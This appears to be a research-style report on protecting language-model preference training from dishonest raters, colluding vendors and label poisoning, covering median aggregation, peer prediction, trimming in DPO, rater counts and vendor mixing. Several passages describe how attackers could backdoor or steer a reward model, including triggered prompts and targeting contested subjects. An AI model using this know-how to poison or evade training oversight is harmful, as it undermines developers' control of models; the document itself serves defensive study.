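In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make one existing method almost worthless, however many honest raters there are, by exaggerating their view of a feature that nobody cares about. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by lying, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that any such method can, in the worst case, achieve no more than $1/k$ of the best possible average satisfaction among $k$ raters. A classic theorem on voting implies that such a method must either always follow one rater or always choose between the same two options, and both can serve the group badly.

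Their alternative is nearly strategyproof. It fits a separate reward model for each rater, takes the median of each feature's weight across raters, and allows cautiously for uncertainty. If five raters' weights for a feature are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the last rater claims 100 instead, the mean rises from 3 to 22 but the median stays at 3. A rater's gain from lying is at most proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of labels from each rater, so four times as many labels would halve this limit.

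This result requires that the model can adjust each feature independently and that each rater's labels cover the range of possible behaviour. One part of the method's error grows with $k\sqrt{d/n}$, so if the number of raters doubles, each must provide four times as many labels to keep that part constant.

The guarantee assumes that one rater lies while the others' answers stay fixed, so it does not cover a coalition. A median still limits what a colluding minority can do. If three honest raters have weights of 1, 2 and 3, two colluders can move the median only between 1 and 3, whereas three colluders could move it anywhere. A developer might apply the same idea to vendors by training a separate reward model on each vendor's labels and using the median score. A party that controlled two of five vendors could then move a score only within the range set by the other three. The proof would not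 carry over automatically, and the vendors would need similar prompts and raters for their scores to be comparable.

### Can payments keep raters honest?

Peer prediction pays raters according to how their answers relate to other raters' answers, so it can reward careful work even when nobody knows the right answer. (Steinhardt and colleagues use the term in their paper's subtitle for peer grading without payments.) In the simplest scheme, two raters earn a bonus when they agree. Two honest raters who are each 80% accurate agree 68% of the time, but two raters who always choose the first response earn the bonus every time.

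A better scheme takes how often two raters' answers match on the same item and subtracts how often they match on different items. Always choosing the first response then earns nothing, while the honest pair earns 18 points if the first response is the better one on half the items. Colluders can still beat this scheme by agreeing on a rule that depends on the item. If they always choose the longer response, and it is listed first on half the items, their answers match every time on the same item and half the time on different items, which earns 50 points.

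Guo and Kong describe schemes for crowds that mix self-interested and adversarial raters. In one, by Schoenebeck and colleagues, self-interested raters can gain very little by rating dishonestly if the other self-interested raters are honest. That could discourage laziness, but someone trying to capture the feedback can pay raters more than the scheme's bonus.

### Removing the most influential labels

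A developer can also make training less sensitive to false labels, even with only one label per comparison. In a simplified DPO model, reversing a label changes the total gradient by a fixed amount, so Yang and colleagues can calculate each comparison's potential influence before training, without knowing which labels are false. Trimming removes the $K$ most influential comparisons, and soft trimming keeps them but gives them less weight.

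If an attacker reverses at most $K$ of $N$ labels, trimming keeps the total pull close to what the full, clean dataset would exert. The difference is at most:

$$B + \frac{K}{N-K}\,\delta$$

Here $B$ is the error caused by discarding honest data, and δ is the largest influence of any remaining comparison. The limit holds whichever labels the attacker chooses, but only if the developer's $K$ is at least the true number of false labels. Setting $K$ too high discards honest data needlessly.

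Yang and colleagues tested the methods on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, with 30% of the labels reversed. The table shows how much each model's choices among 100 responses differed from those of a model trained on clean data, with zero meaning no difference. The penalty increases as the model moves further from its starting point.

| Training method | Random labels reversed | Most influential labels reversed | Labels chosen to reach a target |
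|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft trimming | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Penalty only | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming and penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random noise | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

The correction for random noise did best against random errors and worst against the targeted attack, so success against careless raters is weak evidence of protection against planned manipulation. Against the targeted attack, trimming alone did slightly worse than no defence, because it removed only 42% of the false labels. Combining trimming with the penalty helped, but most of the improvement came from the penalty.

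These defences also do some harm when there is no attack. When the developer wrongly expected 48,000 false labels in clean data, trimming caused a divergence of 0.018 and soft trimming 0.007. In further tests on three datasets, the versions with a penalty beat ordinary DPO when 20–30% of labels were false, but could do worse than it when fewer were. Most of the poisoning attacks that researchers have simulated used 5% or less. The main experiments used simple models with 384 features, so it is unclear how well trimming would protect a large language model.

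### Do robust rules silence honest minorities?

Any rule that gives less weight to unusual answers can also discount honest raters with unusual views. Suppose 80 raters belong to one community and 20 to another. On 70% of comparisons, both communities want the same answer, and raters choose it 90% of the time. On the other 30%, the communities want opposite answers, and raters choose their own community's answer 90% of the time.

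The majority vote will nearly always match the larger community's view. Measured against that vote, the larger community's members seem 90% accurate and the smaller community's members 66%. Their simplified Dawid-Skene weights are then 2.20 and 0.66, so the smaller community's share of the total weight falls from 20% to 7%. Its members lose influence even on factual questions, where they are as accurate as anyone else.

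Majority voting can have a similar effect without weights. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites Prabhakaran and colleagues (2021), who found that majority voting can under-represent some sociodemographic groups. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that methods like theirs could obscure genuine minority perspectives. Community Notes reduces the problem by rewarding agreement across viewpoints, but this favours answers both sides accept over those that matter only to a minority.

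Filtering out inconsistent raters can also change the result. In data analysed for *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), inconsistent raters were also more lenient about what counts as harmful. When the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote, using only the more consistent half of the raters reversed the verdict on 17 prompts. A developer who filters raters to remove noise might therefore make its model stricter without realizing it.

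In the method of Steinhardt and colleagues, the developer keeps whichever group of raters agrees with the developer's own scores. A minority with its own tastes would form a separate group, just as colluders would, so the developer could discard it too. This protects the model from outsiders but gives the developer's staff more influence over it.

A developer can reduce the harm by measuring reliability only on questions with a clear right answer. In the example, both communities would be equally accurate on gold questions about facts, so they would get the same weight. The developer could then report their preferences separately where they differ, instead of treating one side as mistaken. But a colluding group that answered every factual question correctly would still keep its full influence on matters of taste.

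## How many independent raters are needed?

The number of raters a developer needs depends on what it wants them to do. Detecting that people prefer one model to another by 55% to 45% takes about a thousand independent judgments. Stopping a few attackers from steering a model may take more than a thousand people or far fewer, depending on who decides which comparisons each rater sees. To protect against a captured vendor, the developer needs raters from other vendors, because a captured vendor can direct any raters it adds.

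### Averaging out noise

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* gives a formula for the simplest case, in which a developer wants to know which of two models people prefer. Let δ be the distance between the true share and one half, so that δ is 0.05 for a 55–45 preference. To have a 90% chance of detecting the preference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the developer needs about this many judgments:

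$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting a 60–40 preference takes 263 judgments, a 55–45 preference takes 1,051, and a 52–48 preference takes about 6,600. Close results are fairly common. In Chatbot Arena's records, 34 pairs of models had at least 200 decisive votes. Six of those pairs split 60–40 or closer, and the median margin among the six would take 506 votes to detect.

The formula also applies to some kinds of manipulation. If honest raters would split evenly on a subject, reliably detecting a three-percentage-point shift takes about 2,900 independent judgments.

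Even a tiny correlation can put these targets out of reach. If any two judgments had a correlation of 0.0001, a developer would need 1,174 judgments instead of 1,051. At 0.001, no number would be enough, because the effective number of raters could never exceed 1,000. The target is still reachable if raters are correlated only within separate groups. With a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, a developer would need about 22,000 raters in groups of 200, but only about 2,000 in groups of ten.

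*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* also tests for correlation by comparing ordinary standard errors with ones that allow votes on the same prompt to be correlated. The two were practically identical, with a median ratio of 1.000, and the paper concludes that correlation was negligible. But nearly every prompt had received only one vote, so the two would have been almost the same even if votes on the same prompt were correlated.

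The test also reveals little about raters who share an employer, because it groups votes by prompt. If a vendor told 1,000 employees to favour the same model and gave each a different prompt, every group would contain a single vote and the test would find no correlation. Detecting the vendor's influence would require grouping the votes by employer and comparing several employers. Chatbot Arena's records can't support that comparison, since its voters are visitors to a public website.

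### Outvoting attackers

Attackers pose a different problem, because their errors all point the same way. The simplest calculation assumes that a developer assigns comparisons at random from a large pool, that everyone does the same amount of work, and that attackers always choose the same wrong response. If attackers are a share $q$ of the raters, the chance that they hold at least two of three labels is:

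$$P(\text{attacker majority}) = 3q^2(1-q) + q^3$$

With one label per comparison, attackers who make up 5% of raters decide 5% of comparisons. With three labels, they hold a majority on 0.7%, and with five, on 0.12%. If they make up 20% of raters, the figures for one, three and five labels are 20%, 10.4% and 5.8%.

These numbers overstate how much extra labels protect against attackers, because attackers can also win when honest raters make mistakes. If honest raters are independently right 75% of the time, the majority vote of three is wrong on 16% of comparisons. Replacing one of them with an attacker raises that to 44%. With five raters, replacing one raises the error rate from 10% to 26%.

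An accuracy of 75% is plausible for preference labels. Two such raters with independent errors would agree on 62.5% of comparisons, close to the 63% that Bai and colleagues found. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper. That would imply an accuracy of about 84% if their errors were also independent.

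The table gives the share of all comparisons on which the majority is wrong, allowing for both attackers and honest errors.

| Attackers' share of raters | One label | Three labels | Five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 16% | 10% |
| 5% | 29% | 20% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 35% | 32% |

More labels per comparison reduce the total error in every row, but they do not reduce the error that attackers add. When attackers are 5% of raters, they add about four percentage points of error regardless of the number of labels. When they are 20%, they add 15 points with one label and 21 with five.

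Extra labels help much more on clear-cut questions. If honest raters are right 95% of the time and attackers are still 5% of raters, the attackers add 4.8 percentage points of error with one label per question, 1.9 with three and 0.7 with five. An attacker would therefore do better to target subjects where honest people often disagree.

A reward model also learns from many similar comparisons, so the answer that most labels favor matters more than the verdict on any single comparison. If honest raters are right 75% of the time, attackers make the wrong answer more common once they are more than a third of the raters. This threshold is the same with one, three or five labels per comparison, because a majority vote only strengthens whichever answer is already more common.

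### How many people is 5% of the labels?

Poisoning experiments measure attacks by the share of the dataset that is poisoned. The number of raters an attacker must recruit to reach a given share depends on how evenly the work is divided.

About 20 people produced some 80% of Anthropic's 2022 dataset. If each of them supplied 4%, the whole workforce had no more statistical weight than about 31 people doing equal work, even if hundreds of others contributed a little:

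$$\frac{1}{20 \times 0.04^2} \approx 31$$

If the work was equally concentrated in the 42,000 or so harmlessness comparisons that Rando and Tramèr poisoned, a typical prolific rater supplied about 1,700 of them, or roughly 420 conversations, since a conversation usually contained about four comparisons. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons misled the reward model, which is only an eighth of this rater's output, or about 53 conversations. Changing the final model took 5%, slightly more than one such rater could supply, so an attacker would need two.

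OpenAI also used a small workforce for InstructGPT, hiring about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. If they had split the work equally, each would have done about 2.5% of it. The table compares these two cases with larger workforces in which everyone does the same amount.

| Workforce | People needed to supply 0.5% of labels | People needed to supply 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prolific raters, at 4% each | 1 | 2 |
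| 40 equal contractors | 1 | 2 |
| 1,000 equal contractors | 5 | 50 |
| 10,000 equal contractors | 50 | 500 |

Some OpenAI projects now have more than ten thousand workers, and recruiting 500 of them in secret would be much harder than recruiting two. But a large workforce protects a model only if the developer limits how much each person contributes. If 20 people on a ten-thousand-person project produced 80% of its labels, two of them could still supply more than 5%.

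A developer can work out the cap on each person's share of the labels from the threat it has in mind. To keep any five colluders below 0.5% of the labels, it must cap each person at just under 0.1%, which requires more than 1,000 people. The cap has to apply to people rather than accounts, since one person may run several accounts.

Such a cap would also replace most of the work of prolific raters, who know the instructions well, with work from many newcomers, who need training and may be less careful. It would also have slowed the project, because Anthropic's raters on Mechanical Turk, who were paid by the task, produced data much faster than its Upwork contractors.

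### Twenty vendors, or three on every comparison?

The developer has to limit each vendor's share as well. If vendors supply equal numbers of labels, keeping each one below 5% takes more than 20 vendors, and below 0.5% takes more than 200. Lambert puts a small contract at about $500,000, so 21 vendors would cost over $10 million and 201 over $100 million. Few developers could manage that many contracts, and there may not be 200 capable vendors with separate owners.

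A developer can instead take the three labels for each comparison from three different vendors. One captured vendor then never supplies a majority of the labels, even if the developer uses only three vendors in total. An attacker has to capture two vendors to decide comparisons outright.

The captured vendor still has a vote on each comparison it judges, so this arrangement does not always reduce the average error. For example, a developer with three vendors, one of them captured, might collect three labels per comparison. The developer can either mix the vendors on every comparison or give each vendor a third of the comparisons to label alone.

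| Accuracy of honest raters | Errors when each vendor works alone | Errors when vendors are mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 44% | 44% |
| 95% | 34% | 10% |

When honest raters are right 95% of the time, two of them usually outvote the captured one. At 75%, one of the two is often wrong, and mixing only spreads the same amount of damage over more comparisons. Below 75%, mixing increases the average error. This break-even point does not depend on how many vendors the developer uses.

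At any level of rater accuracy, mixing vendors on each comparison also lets the developer see when one vendor keeps disagreeing with the others. The developer can't see this if each vendor labels a separate set of comparisons.

Hidden links between vendors weaken the protection. If two of $V$ vendors secretly have the same owner, and the developer picks three vendors at random for each comparison, the owner holds a majority on this share of comparisons:

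$$\frac{6}{V(V-1)}$$

Suppose three vendors, drawn at random from a developer's pool, rate each comparison, and the majority decides. If two vendors in the pool have the same owner, that owner can decide every comparison when the pool has three vendors, 30% of comparisons when it has five, and about 7% when it has ten. A developer that is unsure who owns its vendors therefore has a reason to use a pool of more than three.

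Bai and colleagues used a related technique to test reinforcement learning. They split their data in half, trained a preference model on each half, and used one to check a language model optimised against the other. Random halves would both contain ratings from the same attackers, so dividing the data by vendor would be more useful against capture. A response that scored well only with the captured vendor's preference model would then stand out.

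### Random assignment

Most of these calculations assume that attackers cannot choose what they label. A developer can ensure this fairly easily by having its software assign comparisons to raters at random.

In an earlier example, an attacker with 0.5% of all labels gained a quarter of those on one subject by concentrating on it. Under random assignment, the same attacker would receive about ten of the 2,000 comparisons on that subject. To get a quarter of the comparisons, the attacker would have to control a quarter of the workforce.

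Random assignment also works well against ordinary unreliability. In *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011), the organiser decides how many workers judge each task and how many tasks each worker receives, then matches them at random. Combined with a method that estimates each worker's reliability, this comes close to the lowest error that any assignment and any method of combining answers could achieve on the same budget. The result does not cover attackers who lie selectively.

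The developer has to assign tasks to individual raters itself. If it sends a vendor a large batch and lets managers distribute the work, dishonest managers can send the sensitive comparisons to raters they have chosen. Letting raters pick their own tasks creates a similar opening. Contractors on the OpenAI project that Cox described choose tasks from a dashboard, and an attacker could exploit that if the dashboard showed each task's subject or let people skip tasks freely.

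The need for expertise limits how randomly raters can be assigned. If only 20 of 10,000 raters can judge questions in a particular language or branch of medicine, an attacker needs only two of them to control 10% of the labels on that subject. The developer should therefore count its independent raters separately for each area of expertise.

### Separating the prompt from the rating

A rater who writes their own prompts bypasses random assignment by choosing the subject. Rando and Tramèr's backdoor depended on this, because no honest rater judged a prompt that contained the trigger.

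They did not test their suggestion of having one person write the prompt and another rate the responses, but the arithmetic is encouraging. If attackers make up 5% of both writers and raters, and the software chooses the second person at random, an attacker both writes and labels only 0.25% of the data:

$$0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$$

In the harmlessness data, that would be about 105 comparisons instead of 2,100. Honest raters would label the other 2,000 or so triggered prompts, and most of their labels would train the reward model to ignore the trigger. If honest raters are right 75% of the time, more than a third of all raters would have to be attackers to reverse the preference on triggered prompts.

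The two people should also work for different vendors. Otherwise a captured vendor could supply both, and the separation would achieve nothing against it.

In a live conversation, a developer could let the writer choose how the conversation continues but train only on a second person's label. The second person would also have to read the conversation, and may not know what the writer wanted. According to Rando and Tramèr, Anthropic did not explore the idea because it got good results with one person doing both jobs.

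Attackers who write prompts keep some influence even when others rate the responses. They can fill the dataset with questions on which honest raters will favour the attackers' preferred outcome, as in the simulated arena attack that used Hungarian prompts. Developers could write the prompts themselves, but a fixed set covers less of what real users ask. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, preferences varied about 1.5 times as much between user-written prompts as between curated ones.

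### More labels per comparison or more comparisons?

Giving every comparison three labels instead of one triples the cost, or leaves the developer with a third as many comparisons for the same money. Most research on this trade-off concerns evaluation, in which people label test items to compare finished models. It usually favours labelling more items over collecting more labels per item.

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that, with a large enough labelling budget, collecting one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the more accurate of two classifiers, programs that sort items into two categories. If raters are right 75% of the time, taking the majority of three labels per item widens the expected gap between the classifiers' scores by a factor of 1.375. Labelling three times as many items once each has roughly the same effect as widening the gap by a factor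 of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, so it helps more.

The theorem can fail when label errors systematically favour the worse classifier. Dorner and Hardt consider this case unusual, but an attacker promoting a worse model would create such errors.

Two other studies reached similar conclusions with human ratings. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), rating a set of documents once produced more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found that, in three datasets, the second extra vote on an item improved predictions only 32–38% as much as the first. At all 15 budget levels tested, spreading the budget across items did better than concentrating it.

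*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) reports that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten raters per item, whereas more items are better for checking whether a model matches the majority. The underlying study, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), found that 1,000 labels or fewer could be enough for every dataset on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item.

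The number rises further when the analysis accounts for individual raters' habits. On a dataset of chatbot safety ratings, Pandita and colleagues found that the best number of raters per item for one measure rose from 40 to 100 when they tracked how each person rated across items. A developer with only three labels per item would have similar difficulty telling a minority's honest view from an attack.

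The evidence is mixed on whether training benefits more from repeated labels or from more examples. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added label errors to images of handwritten digits and found that repeating labels became more valuable as the errors increased. Dorner and Hardt cite one study with a similar result for decision trees and another in which more examples worked better for fine-tuning language models. Preference labels are noisy, which favours repeating them, but reward models are usually language models, which may favour labelling more examples.

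The benefit of repeated labels also depends on how the developer uses them. Dorner and Hardt cite research in which training on each label separately worked better than merging the labels when raters often disagreed. Training this way would leave attackers with the same share of the training data as before, so repetition alone would not reduce their influence.

Combining labels better can help as much as buying more of them. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) simulated 12 annotators, two of them adversarial and the rest ranging from mediocre to expert, and trained classifiers on their combined labels. The table shows the most accurate classifier's F1 score, which rises as it finds more of the correct items and includes fewer wrong ones. Training on perfect labels gave a score of 99.7.

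| Votes per item | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.6 | 97.3 |
| 5 | 97.0 | 98.8 |
| 7 | 97.9 | 99.2 |

The Dawid-Skene method with three votes per item did better than a majority vote with five. But the simulated adversaries were mild, since they were right 35–50% of the time and did not coordinate. Colluders can make Dawid-Skene give them more weight than honest raters. The simulation also kept the number of items fixed, so it does not show whether extra votes help more than extra items.

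A developer can also collect second labels for only some comparisons and use them to check vendors instead of as votes. If honest raters are right 75% of the time, two of them from different vendors will disagree on 37.5% of comparisons. A captured vendor that always gives the wrong answer on one subject will disagree with honest raters on 75% of comparisons about that subject. If other vendors repeat 30 of a vendor's comparisons on that subject, the developer should see about 11 disagreements if the vendor is honest and 22 or 23 if it is captured. Investigating every vendor with at least 20 disagreements would catch about 90% of captured vendors and wrongly flag about one honest vendor in a thousand.

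The check works only if the developer looks at each subject separately. When the captured subject makes up 1% of a vendor's work, the vendor's overall disagreement rate rises only from 37.5% to about 37.9%. Checking 20 vendors on 50 sensitive subjects would take 30,000 extra labels. Giving three labels to every comparison in a dataset the size of Anthropic's, which has 160,000 comparisons, would take 320,000 extra labels. A high disagreement rate shows only that a vendor differs from the others, so the developer's staff would still have to read some comparisons to find out who is right.
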